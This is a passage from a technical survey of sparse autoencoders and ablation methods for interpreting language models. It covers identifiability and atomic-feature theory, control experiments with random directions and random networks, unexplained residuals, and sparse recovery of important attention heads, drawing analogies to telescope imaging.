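In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse an autoencoder with no biases and no ℓ1 penalty, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. When the overlapping directions form regular shapes, such as the 120° triangle, the true dictionary is an optimal solution, but the latents can still be wrong. For true values of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), the autoencoder returns (0.3, 0, 0). Some of this loss is unavoidable, because (0.4, 0.2, 0) gives the same activation and no decoder could distinguish it from the true values. But the autoencoder does not return that simpler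 answer either.

Cui and colleagues guarantee recovery only in the limit where each feature is almost never active, and only if no two feature directions have a positive inner product. The first condition means that nearly every non-zero activation contains a single feature. The second means that any cross-talk between features is negative, so ReLU removes it. If there are exactly as many latents as features, the solution is also unique.

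Language models are far from this limit. If features occur independently and an average of 0.1 are active per input, about 95% of the inputs with any active feature have just one. If the average is 50, practically none do. The condition on the directions is also restrictive. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can have no positive inner products with each other, so a layer with 2,304 dimensions could have at most 4,608 features. As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues give less weight to reconstruction errors in dimensions that many features share, and they report more interpretable latents.

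Training can also stop at a poor solution. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that an approximate form of the objective is piecewise biconvex. As long as the set of features each latent responds to stays the same, the loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is fixed. It need not be convex in both together, so training can settle at a point where changing either one alone would not lower the loss.

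Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents. The first latent responds equally to both features and has the decoder direction (½, ½), while the second never activates. The autoencoder reconstructs both features as (½, ½), for a total squared error of 1, although zero is possible. Adjusting the first latent cannot reduce the error, and the second receives no training signal because its output is always zero. They prove that similar traps exist for every way of grouping the features that an encoder could produce. Restarting inactive latents in the direction of badly reconstructed inputs helps training escape, and lowered the final loss on Llama 3.1 8B.

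When an autoencoder has more latents than there are features, even zero loss does not guarantee that it has found the features' directions. In one synthetic case, an autoencoder reached almost zero loss although none of its directions matched the four true ones. Tang and colleagues therefore tie some latents to directions that researchers already know, such as the average activation for a labelled category. In a test with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, a TopK autoencoder recovered 87.6% of the other features with this method and 84.9% without it. The sparsity rule made a much larger difference, since a ReLU autoencoder recovered none of the other features with or without the known directions.

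The approximate loss treats features as if they occurred one at a time, and the bound on its error grows with the square of the average number of active features. About ten features were active at once in the test just described, so the theory does not strictly apply to it. Shi and colleagues caution that neither analysis shows that every trained dictionary must fail in these ways.

### Making the answer repeatable

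*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) aims for repeatability. It calls an autoencoder identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and the same feature values, apart from order and sign. At least one run is wrong if the two disagree, though they could also agree on a wrong answer.

A repeatable dictionary does not guarantee repeatable feature values. In the 120° example, two different sparse lists of values can give the same activation if values can be negative, so two encoders with identical dictionaries could still assign different values to it. Nelson and colleagues prove that both the dictionary and the values are nearly identifiable if the reconstruction error is low, the combinations of features are varied enough, and the dictionary meets a relaxed form of restricted isometry. The relaxed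 condition has to hold only for the latents active in any two actual inputs, rather than for every possible combination of latents.

They make three changes to a TopK autoencoder:

1. The encoder keeps the k readings with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. Ordinary TopK autoencoders often learn a direction and its opposite as separate latents, and such a pair has the highest possible coherence.
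2. Training penalises the squared inner products between directions that compete to explain the same input. This brings the dictionary closer to the relaxed isometry condition.
3. The encoder makes five passes instead of one. Each pass takes the previous list of values into account, so it can correct for cross-talk.

The table adds these changes one at a time. Agreement between two runs is the number of latents active in both, divided by the number active in either. Every dictionary has 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions.

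| Autoencoder | Synthetic data: error | Synthetic data: agreement | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 11% | 0.166 | 40% |
| With negative values | 0.318 | 49% | 0.177 | 63% |
| With overlap penalty | 0.318 | 49% | 0.179 | 53% |
| With five passes | 0.001 | 99.7% | 0.148 | 38% |

On synthetic data, the full set of changes made the autoencoder almost perfectly repeatable. Part of the improvement came from the test, because the synthetic features had negative values that ordinary TopK cannot represent. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the five-pass encoder had the lowest error and the lowest agreement. The overlap penalty lowered agreement between the encoders, but when orthogonal matching pursuit replaced them, the penalty raised agreement from 40% to 47%. The penalty had therefore improved the dictionary in a way the one-pass encoder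 could not use.

Nelson and colleagues attribute the poor result with five passes to training difficulties. It may also be that Pythia's activations are not exact sparse combinations of 4,096 directions. In that case, many dictionaries might fit about equally well, and a more powerful encoder would increase their number.

Wang and colleagues fix the order of the latents by changing the objective so that the most widely used ones come first. On synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, this raised the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions from 0.48 to 0.81. Between runs on Gemma-2-2B, the order became more consistent, but the directions across the whole dictionary matched less well than those of the comparison autoencoders.

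### The theory of atomic features

The uniqueness theorem of Hillar and Sommer compares dictionaries of one fixed size and sparsity, which nobody knows for a real network. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, allow both to vary. They start from a postulate about the representation f(x) that a language model gives to a text x:

f(x) = Az(x) for every x

Here A has M unit-length columns, and z(x) has no negative entries and at most K non-zero ones. There must also be a constant γ > 0 such that ‖Av‖₂ ≥ γ‖v‖₂ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries. This is the lower bound in the restricted isometry property, and it implies the spark condition. Peng and colleagues call the features in z atomic.

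Their first theorem assumes that the texts explore every combination of K features thoroughly. Suppose another dictionary meets the same length condition and also fits every text exactly, with m directions and at most k active features. Then:

- k cannot be smaller than K.
- If m = M and k = K, it is the atomic dictionary in a different order.
- If m is smaller than M, k must be at least 2K.

For example, with a million atomic features and K = 50, a dictionary with one direction fewer would need at least 100 active features for some text. The theorem does not rule out dictionaries with more than M directions.

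Peng and colleagues compare this to choosing a vocabulary. Someone who usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent "sidewalktree" to use one word instead of two. But they would then need both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" to describe a tree on its own, where "tree" would have been enough. The proof links each atomic direction to the competing directions that reconstruct it. If k is less than 2K, then by a matching theorem from graph theory, each atomic direction can be paired with a different competing one, so the competing dictionary cannot be smaller.

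An actual autoencoder may have far fewer latents than the network has features, and it only approximates the data. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the fraction of texts in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over all except the m most common atoms. A dictionary of size m recovers atom i, to any chosen accuracy short of perfect, if

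pᵢ ≥ C T(m)

where C is a constant that depends on the accuracy but not on m or M. The dictionary must have the correct sparsity K and an error within a constant factor of the best possible. No atom may always accompany another, and the feature values must be well spread. Since T(m) shrinks as m grows, larger dictionaries are guaranteed to keep the most common atoms and add rarer ones.

If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as √m, where m is the size of the dictionary. Ignoring the unknown constant, that is 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 and 362 for one of 131,072. Simulated autoencoders recovered a much larger share.

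A third theorem covers families of one parent and two children, such as "animal" with "dog" and "cat", where a child is never active without its parent. The directions are not unique in this case, because for any λ ≥ 0

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λa_p)

where p marks the parent and c the child. Both sides use two features that are active on exactly the same texts, so an autoencoder can recover when each feature is active even though the child's direction remains uncertain. The theorem guarantees this for sufficiently common families.

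This result differs from Dorrell's because the objectives differ. An ℓ1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the latents' absolute values, so merging "dog" with "animal" reduces it however large the dictionary is. Dorrell shows that as the dictionary becomes very wide, latents keep splitting until every distinct direction in the data has its own. Peng and colleagues instead limit the number of active latents to K. Once the dictionary has room for separate parent and child latents, and K allows both to be active, merging them no longer improves the objective.

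### Tests on two embedding models

The theorems lead to three predictions. Many features of a small autoencoder should persist in all larger ones, autoencoders trained on different texts should share features, and large enough autoencoders should recover both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and on llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn each text into a single list of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They used 90 million texts and TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

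Peng and colleagues checked which directions in the autoencoder with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger autoencoder. The figures were 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. When they compared activation patterns instead of directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist across sizes.

**Training data.** Autoencoders with 16,384 latents, trained on five different selections of the texts, shared 26% to 59% of their directions from one selection to another. For comparison, Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. At most 15% of its directions matched, with a median of 1%.

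Peng and colleagues labelled examples using hierarchies based on initial letters, geography and biological species. At every level of each hierarchy, average recovery was best at one of the two largest sizes. Some parent features disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones. The table shows the share of examples that the Gemini latent best matching "begins with a" detected for each of four two-letter beginnings.

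| Latents in the autoencoder | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the medium size, most of the other beginnings now had separate latents. The direction for "ab", for instance, was roughly 0.85 times the largest autoencoder's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller autoencoders use as many active latents (k) as the largest one, so the main cause was probably that k had been set too low.

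These results support the postulate because they could easily have been different. Earlier work suggested that features are unstable and only become narrower as autoencoders grow. If that were all that happened, few of the 4,096 directions would have persisted at every larger size, and the "a" feature would not have reappeared.

These results do not prove the postulate, because recurring topics in the texts could also produce them. Sparse methods might keep finding the most prominent topics whether or not the model builds its representations from atoms. The comparison with principal components shows that similar data alone do not make every method agree. But principal component analysis is not sparse, so the comparison cannot show whether the agreement comes from atoms or from sparse methods in general. The theory also did not predict the figure of 70%. Its constants are unknown, and a much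 lower figure would have been compatible with it.

The matching rule is fairly loose as well. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46° apart, which is much closer than two random directions would be in 3,072 dimensions but far from identical. Nobody knows the true K for these models, or whether the trained autoencoders come close enough to the lowest possible error for the theorem to apply. Peng and colleagues tested only the final embeddings of texts, and suggest the activations passed between layers as a next step.

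A more decisive test would be to repeat the comparison on artificial representations with the same overall statistics as the real ones but no atomic features. If about 70% of the directions persisted there too, their persistence would come from the autoencoders and would not be evidence about the language model.

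## Controls for recovered features in trained networks

Researchers use controls to test whether an SAE's directions come from the network or from the method. They change one part of the procedure and check whether the result changes. For example, if an SAE scores just as well with random directions, its score is not evidence that it has learned the right ones.

### Random directions

Korznikov and colleagues applied this control to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The equivalent for a telescope would be to deconvolve an image with another array's dirty beam. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

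1. The decoder directions are random and never change.
2. The directions start at random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.
3. The encoder weights are random and never change, so chance largely determines which texts activate each latent.

The table gives results for SAEs with an average of 160 active latents. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces. Probing accuracy measures how well the best latent or the best five predict a labelled property, such as a text's language. The editing score, explained in a later subsection, measures how cleanly researchers can change one fact by swapping latents.

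| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

SAEs with near-random directions also did well on automated interpretability. In this test, a language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most strongly. A second copy of the model then uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the latent. These predictions were correct 88% of the time for the near-random directions and 90% for the fully trained ones.

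No single restricted version matched the trained SAE on every measure. The term "near-random" also overstates the restriction. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn up to 37° from its starting position, so one that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a minimum of 0.95, which limits the turn to 18° and the similarity to about 0.3. Under this tighter limit, single-latent probing fell only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64, and editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

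Shi and colleagues point out that the restricted SAEs still learn everything that the researchers did not freeze. In tests with three random seeds, fully trained SAEs scored significantly higher than restricted ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. But the gaps are often so small that a high score does not establish that an SAE has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the measures, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

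### Random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Astronomers do something similar when they image a simulated point to see whether a false ring appears.

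In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave the trained network a new random vector each time a word appeared. The test can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but not a lack of learning.

One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, because any particular word is rare, and a random network preserves that sparsity. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activate each latent. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the randomised networks they still responded to only one or a few. This measure separates the two kinds of network better than the interpretability score does.

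A chess study provides stronger evidence that SAEs can find what a network has learned. Karvonen and colleagues, as described by Shi and colleagues, studied a transformer trained on lists of chess moves, where the true board position is always known. They used SAE latents to reconstruct the board and scored the result from 0 to 1. The best SAEs reached 0.85 on the trained network and 0.01 on a randomly initialised one. Linear probes reached 0.98, so the SAEs missed some of the information.

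That study also tested whether easily guessed positions raised the score. At the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, the score was still 0.52. It fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, since those can be guessed without following the game.

### Repeating the training

A third control changes only the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. The Event Horizon Telescope's blind teams provided a similar check, but they also used different methods. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using the same texts in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner latent in the other SAE. By this test,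 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

Smaller SAEs agree more. Shi and colleagues cite a pair with 3,072 latents in which 94% had a match, though under a looser matching rule. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear explanations, so a single run misses interpretable features that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

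Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and used decoder directions alone to check how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

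Removing the unstable latents barely reduced the explained variance, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of stable latents to compensate for their activating less often. The unstable latents often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. They occupied fewer dimensions than the stable latents, and largely the same dimensions in every run.

This suggests that different runs can describe the same region of activation space with different sets of directions. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues created synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 80 with unrelated directions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in almost every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The previous section's uniqueness theory explains why. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the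 20 violate the spark condition if two features can be active together. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that unstable latents in real networks may have other causes.

When the experiment was repeated on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although latents could still get high interpretability scores. The drop is some of the best evidence that recurring directions reflect what the network has learned, because the SAE method was the same in both cases.

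Retraining with different seeds cannot reveal an error that every run makes. SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty were the most repeatable in this study, with 81% of latents stable and less than 1% unstable, but Dorrell's analysis shows that this penalty would favour merging "dog" with "animal" whatever the seed. In the synthetic test by Wang and colleagues, which had 100 known features, directions from two ordinary SAEs were more similar to each other (0.57 on average) than to the true directions (0.48).

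When separately trained networks agree on a feature, the seed or starting weights are less likely to explain it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows why raw activations can hide such agreement. If two networks compress the same 1,000 features into 100 dimensions with different random matrices, a standard similarity measure gives only about 0.09. In simulations, SAEs trained without access to the true features restored part of the lost similarity. In pretrained vision and language models, SAE latents were also more alike than raw activations. We would expect this if SAEs partly undo superposition, but both networks receive the same inputs, which could also make their latents similar.

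### Synthetic activations

With synthetic activations, as with synthetic skies, researchers can compare what they recover directly with the truth. In the test described in the first section, SAEs mostly missed the rarer features. Korznikov and colleagues also ran an easier version in which all 3,200 features were equally common. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the feature directions. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents across a batch rather than for each input, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered three of the 3,200 directions.

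TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where restricted TopK SAEs again scored close to a fully trained one. This shows the main limit of synthetic tests, because researchers build the synthetic activations as sparse combinations of fixed directions, and success on them does not show that a real network has the same structure.

A defender of SAEs could also object that this test is unusually hard, with about 20 active features in 100 dimensions. In the simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, sparse recovery with a known dictionary began to work at a width of about 2k log(m/k). That is about 200 here, so the synthetic SAEs had too few dimensions to infer the feature values reliably. For 160 active features out of 73,728, the same rule gives about 1,960, which is within Gemma-2-2B's width of 2,304. Still, TopK's success in the easier version of the test shows that the directions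 were recoverable.

Researchers can also use known features to test whether a score measures recovery. Shi and colleagues describe an audit by Chanin that used 16,384 synthetic features, some correlated or arranged in hierarchies. Chanin built a perfect answer for 4,096 of them using their true directions and exact values. On one standard measure, which tests whether removing latents also removes a misleading cue, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect answer. On a probing test, SAEs exceeded 99% accuracy although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

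### Changing a feature

Researchers can also change a feature inside a network and check whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. Astronomers cannot run this control because they cannot alter the sky.

The editing score in the table comes from a test of this kind called RAVEL. In the statement "Paris is in France", researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A clean edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. The near-random directions scored as well as the trained ones at layer 12. A trained mask chooses which latents to swap, so a group of latents can produce the right edit even if none matches a feature. At the other two sites Korznikov and colleagues tested, trained and restricted SAEs all scored about 0.5, so the test could hardly distinguish them.

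A stricter test limits the number of latents that can be edited. Shi and colleagues report such a test by Makelov and colleagues, on how GPT-2 chooses the correct name to complete a sentence about two people. Changing a few latents had to produce the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a different sentence. SAEs with frozen random decoders did markedly worse than trained ones, so trained directions allow better control with few edits, at least in this task.

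Interventions are most informative when a hypothesis makes a specific prediction. In Gemma-2-2B, one SAE had a latent for words beginning with "S" that did not activate on the word "short". If feature absorption was the cause, the latent for "short" should have carried the first-letter information instead. When Chanin and colleagues removed that latent, the model's preference for the correct letter fell by more than 6 logits, the units of its output scores. Removing any other latent changed this preference by less than 0.5 logits. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "begins with S" direction from the latent, which confirms that this direction was responsible.

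A successful edit shows that moving along a direction affects behaviour, but not that the direction exactly matches a feature's. In the linear model, moving along a direction with a similarity of 0.6 to a feature's direction changes the feature's reading by 60% as much as moving the same distance along the feature's direction. Even a correct direction is not enough for control if its latent stays inactive. In a toy network studied by Bal, a well-trained SAE matched 22 features closely, but for two of them the matching latent never activated when the feature was present. In a deliberately degraded SAE, this happened for up to 17 features.

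### What the SAE leaves out

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reproduce is its residual, which researchers sometimes call "dark matter". Shi and colleagues cite a study by Engels and colleagues of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share of the variance followed the formula

0.186 + 2.708/m^0.317

where m is the number of latents. This gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 25% for 131,072. If the formula holds for larger SAEs, the share never falls below 18.6%, but that floor is an extrapolation. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic reported that its SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35%.

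A telescope's residual should eventually consist of measurement noise, whose size astronomers can estimate. An activation has no measurement noise, so the whole residual comes from the SAE's failure to describe it. Much of that residual is predictable. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation explained 15–72% of the variance in the residual's entries, on average, and 70–95% of the variance in its squared length. Large SAEs tended to fail on the same words as small ones.

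Some of the residual probably consists of rare features that a larger SAE would find, since the predictable part shrinks as SAEs grow. The other part stays roughly constant and may contain dense structure, which a sparse method represents badly, or errors that the SAE introduces. For example, an ℓ1 penalty makes the values of even correctly identified features too small. Curved structures are also difficult for SAEs. Some models represent the days of the week on a circle, which an SAE may cover with many separate directions.

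The size of the residual does not show how much it matters, because explained variance weights each direction by its variance, not by its effect on the network. In one network, Braun and colleagues found that the direction with the highest variance had no effect on the output after the first word position. An SAE trained for reconstruction used 593 latents for that direction, while one trained to preserve the network's output used two.

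A component can also explain little of a concept's variance and still strongly affect the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues used directions chosen for their effect on the words a model produces. Combinations of 16 such directions captured only 6–7% of a typical concept's variance. When the researchers swapped this part for that of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials. When they swapped everything else instead, it appeared in only 5%. An SAE could therefore explain more than 90% of a concept's variance and still miss the part that controls what the model writes. Nobody appears to have replicated this result, which comes from models that outsiders cannot inspect.

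Attempts to explain a whole computation also leave a residual that the recovered features don't account for. In an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced parts of the network with sparse features and traced how each influenced the output. About 39% of the influence, weighted by strength, still passed through the residual. A related study of Claude 3.5 Haiku produced satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts tried. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team, which long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, now gives more priority to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 18 months.

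## Ablation patterns as measurements of a network's components

Ablation is the closest working parallel to aperture synthesis because researchers choose every measurement by deciding which components to switch off, much as an observatory chooses its baselines. By contrast, nobody can add a row to a trained network's dictionary. Ablation shows which components a task needs, but it doesn't show which features the network represents.

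### One equation per run

Bair and colleagues describe n runs on a model with N attention heads by

y = β₀ + Φx + ε

As in the first section, y lists the scores, each row of Φ is an ablation mask, and x lists the effect of removing each head. The new term β₀ is the accuracy with every head on, and ε includes any interactions between heads. The method has four steps:

1. Choose 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
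2. In each run, set the outputs of a chosen group of heads to zero and record the accuracy.
3. Estimate x with the Lasso, a noise-tolerant relative of basis pursuit, which minimises ‖y − β₀ − Φx‖₂²/(2n) + λ‖x‖₁.
4. Take the five heads with the most negative entries, remove them all together, and measure the accuracy on the full test set.

The method relies on the two assumptions from the first section, sparsity (few heads matter) and additivity (their effects roughly add up).

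For Llama 3.1 8B, 100 runs were enough to find five heads whose removal cut accuracy on GSM8K by about 41 percentage points, from 78.5%. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by only one point. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about six points. Across six models, removing the heads found this way lowered it by 23 to 61 points.

Bair and colleagues compared the method with two greedy searches. One-shot greedy removes each head separately and selects the five with the largest effects, which takes 1,024 runs. Full greedy removes the head with the largest effect, tests the others again with that head still removed, and repeats until it has five, which takes 5,120 runs. Removing the sets they found lowered the score by 48 and 55 points, respectively.

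The figure of 100 runs excludes the runs needed to choose the settings. Bair and colleagues tried several combinations of the number of runs and the share of heads to switch off, and kept the combination that picked the five heads that did the most damage when switched off. They recommend starting with three values of each. Trying all nine combinations would take 1,800 runs, more than one-shot greedy needs, although a researcher could reuse good settings for similar tasks.

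### Choosing the masks

The simplest design switches off each head at random with probability p. With p = 2% and 100 runs, each head is off twice on average, but about 13% of the heads (about 136 in Llama 3.1 8B) are never off and so are never measured. Bair and colleagues therefore also tried balanced masks, which switch off every head about equally often. On GSM8K, balanced masks did more damage with 100 runs (48 points) than random masks with 200 (40 points).

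A larger p gives more measurements of each head, but it also damages the whole model, which hides the effect of any one head. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing either of two heads in the second layer lowers the score of 78.5 points by about 77. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal, because they affect many tasks, and exclude them from the results, but these heads still spoil measurements of others. If each is off in two runs, four of the 100 runs score close to zero regardless of which other heads are off, and nearly 80 other heads lose one of their two measurements.

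Compressed sensing suggests that on the order of k log(N/k) runs are enough to find k important heads among N. For k = 5 and N = 1,024, this is about 27, multiplied by an unknown constant. Bair and colleagues say only that this result "informally motivates" their approach, and their masks do not meet the usual conditions for it. If balanced masks assign each head to two of the 100 runs at random, we expect about 106 pairs of heads to share both runs. The two heads in such a pair have identical columns in Φ, so the restricted isometry property fails even at order 2, and no method can determine from these runs which of the two caused a drop.

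More measurements of each head make such coincidences rarer. *See What I See, Know What I Think* switches off about 5% of heads in each of its 200 masks, so each head is off in about ten of them.

### A large drop with low recall

Bair and colleagues also measured recall, the share of one-shot greedy's top heads that their method found. The table gives averages over three repetitions.

| Runs | Drop on GSM8K (points) | Recall of top two | Recall of top five |
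|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.6 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 44.1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 300 | 52.4 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

With 100 runs, the method found on average only one of the top two heads, yet removing the five heads it chose still lowered the score sharply, because the damage is concentrated in very few heads. In one repetition, removing the highest-ranked head alone lowered the score by 28 points. Removing the top two, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16, lowers it by about 35. A search that finds either of them can therefore produce a large drop even if the other heads it picks are minor.

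The reference list is uncertain too. The two greedy searches agree on only three of their five heads, a recall of 0.6, so 0.53 is close to what one could expect. The remaining heads have small effects, and with 100 questions, a single answer changes the accuracy by one percentage point. The evidence for the top two heads is better, because an earlier study by Nikankin and colleagues, using different methods, found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

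The method is therefore useful for finding a few heads that a task depends on, but not for ranking all of them. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reached a similar result with three other models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It used 256 masks that each turned off 32 heads, then 1,024 masks that each turned off 8, and orthogonal matching pursuit instead of the Lasso. This recovered the dominant head for arithmetic in one model and the top head for questions about digits in another, but not all of the top-five sets that direct ablation had found.

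Even a correctly identified head may not have the role that its importance suggests. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one head is important for adding and subtracting clock times. Quirke copied its activation from an addition question into a subtraction question to see whether the model would add instead. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 in a control where both questions asked for the same operation, so the head apparently carried general context rather than an instruction to add.

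How a head is turned off also affects the scores, because zero may be an unusual output for it. When Bair and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average instead of zero, the drop from removing the five heads was 36 points rather than 41.

### Do the effects add up?

Quirke's measurements can be used to test additivity directly. For arithmetic in Qwen, removing each of the top five heads separately lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by a total of 0.385, close to the 0.364 drop from removing all five together. For questions about digits in Mistral 7B, the separate effects added up to 0.718, but the joint effect was 0.543.

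However, Quirke chose these heads because removing any one of them alone has a visible effect. This criterion excludes pairs of heads that compensate for each other's removal, so the test provides little evidence about the cases where additivity fails worst.

The greedy searches provide another test of whether the heads' effects add up. If they did, and there were no noise, both searches would choose the same five heads. On a task that counts swear words, the two sets shared only one head. Removing the full greedy set reduced the count by 88%, compared with 60% for the one-shot set. Some of this gap may be noise, since the test has only 12 prompts, but we would expect a gap if the effect of removing one head depends on which others are already off.

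The universal heads certainly do not add. Two heads that each cost 77 points cannot together cost 154 when the model starts with 78.5.

### Two heads that back each other up

In the first section's example of failed additivity, either of two heads, a and b, could do a job alone. If turning off both lowers the score by 40 points, the drop is 40ab, where a = 1 when head a is off and 0 when it is on, and likewise for b.

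One-shot greedy would miss the pair, even with 1,024 runs and no noise, because ab = 0 whenever one head is on. Full greedy would miss it too, unless it removed one of the two heads for another reason.

Random masks can reveal the pair, but the estimated effect depends on how often heads are turned off. If each head is off independently with probability p, then b is also off in a fraction p of the runs where a is off, so the average drop in those runs is 40p. When a is on, the pair causes no drop. A linear fit therefore gives each of the two heads a slope of 40p.

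| Probability p that a head is off | Fitted importance of each head (points) | Expected runs out of 100 with both off |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20 | 25 |

The network is the same in every row, but the fitted importance of each head ranges from 0.8 to 20 points. The dependence reverses for two heads that are both indispensable, like the universal heads. The drop is then proportional to a + b − ab, and each head's slope is proportional to 1 − p, so it shrinks as p grows.

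At p = 2%, there is only about a 4% chance that any of the 100 runs has both heads off. No analysis of the data can find a redundant pair if the two heads are never off together, so the pair is like an invisible distribution in imaging. Switching off half the heads would solve this, but a language model is unlikely to do the task with half its heads missing.

More runs at p = 50% would not make the linear model correct either, because it has no term for the interaction between the two heads. Its best fit predicts drops of −10 points with both heads on, 10 with one off and 30 with both off, while the true drops are 0, 0 and 40.

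### Fourier coefficients of a set of switches

For each head, define χ = (−1)^mask, which is +1 when the head is on and −1 when it is off. Then a = (1 − χₐ)/2, and multiplying out gives

ab = ¼(1 − χₐ − χ_b + χₐχ_b)

The last term is the interaction. The coefficients of χₐ and χ_b match the linear fit at p = 50%, since a coefficient of −¼ means a difference of ½ between on and off.

Every function of N switches has an expansion of this kind, with one coefficient F(T) for each set T of components:

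f(m) = Σ_T F(T) (−1)^|m∩T|

where |m∩T| is the number of components in T that the mask m switches off. This is a Fourier transform, and it has the same form as the measurement equation of a telescope. The mask takes the place of the baseline (u,v), the set T takes the place of a position on the sky, and F(T) takes the place of the brightness there. Each run measures a sum of all the coefficients, with signs in place of phases.

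However, the "sky" is very large, since 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs and 2¹⁰²⁴ sets in all. Recovery is possible only if nearly all coefficients are close to zero, and even then a program cannot check every set.

### SPEX: folding the coefficients on purpose

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) solves this search problem for a language model's inputs. It masks words or sentences instead of heads, but the mathematics is the same. For example, in the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", a linear method gives "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, whereas SPEX identifies the pair.

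SPEX uses a structured set of masks, which is easiest to see with three components. Suppose that the true function is ab, and we test only these four masks, written in the order a, b, c:

(0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0)

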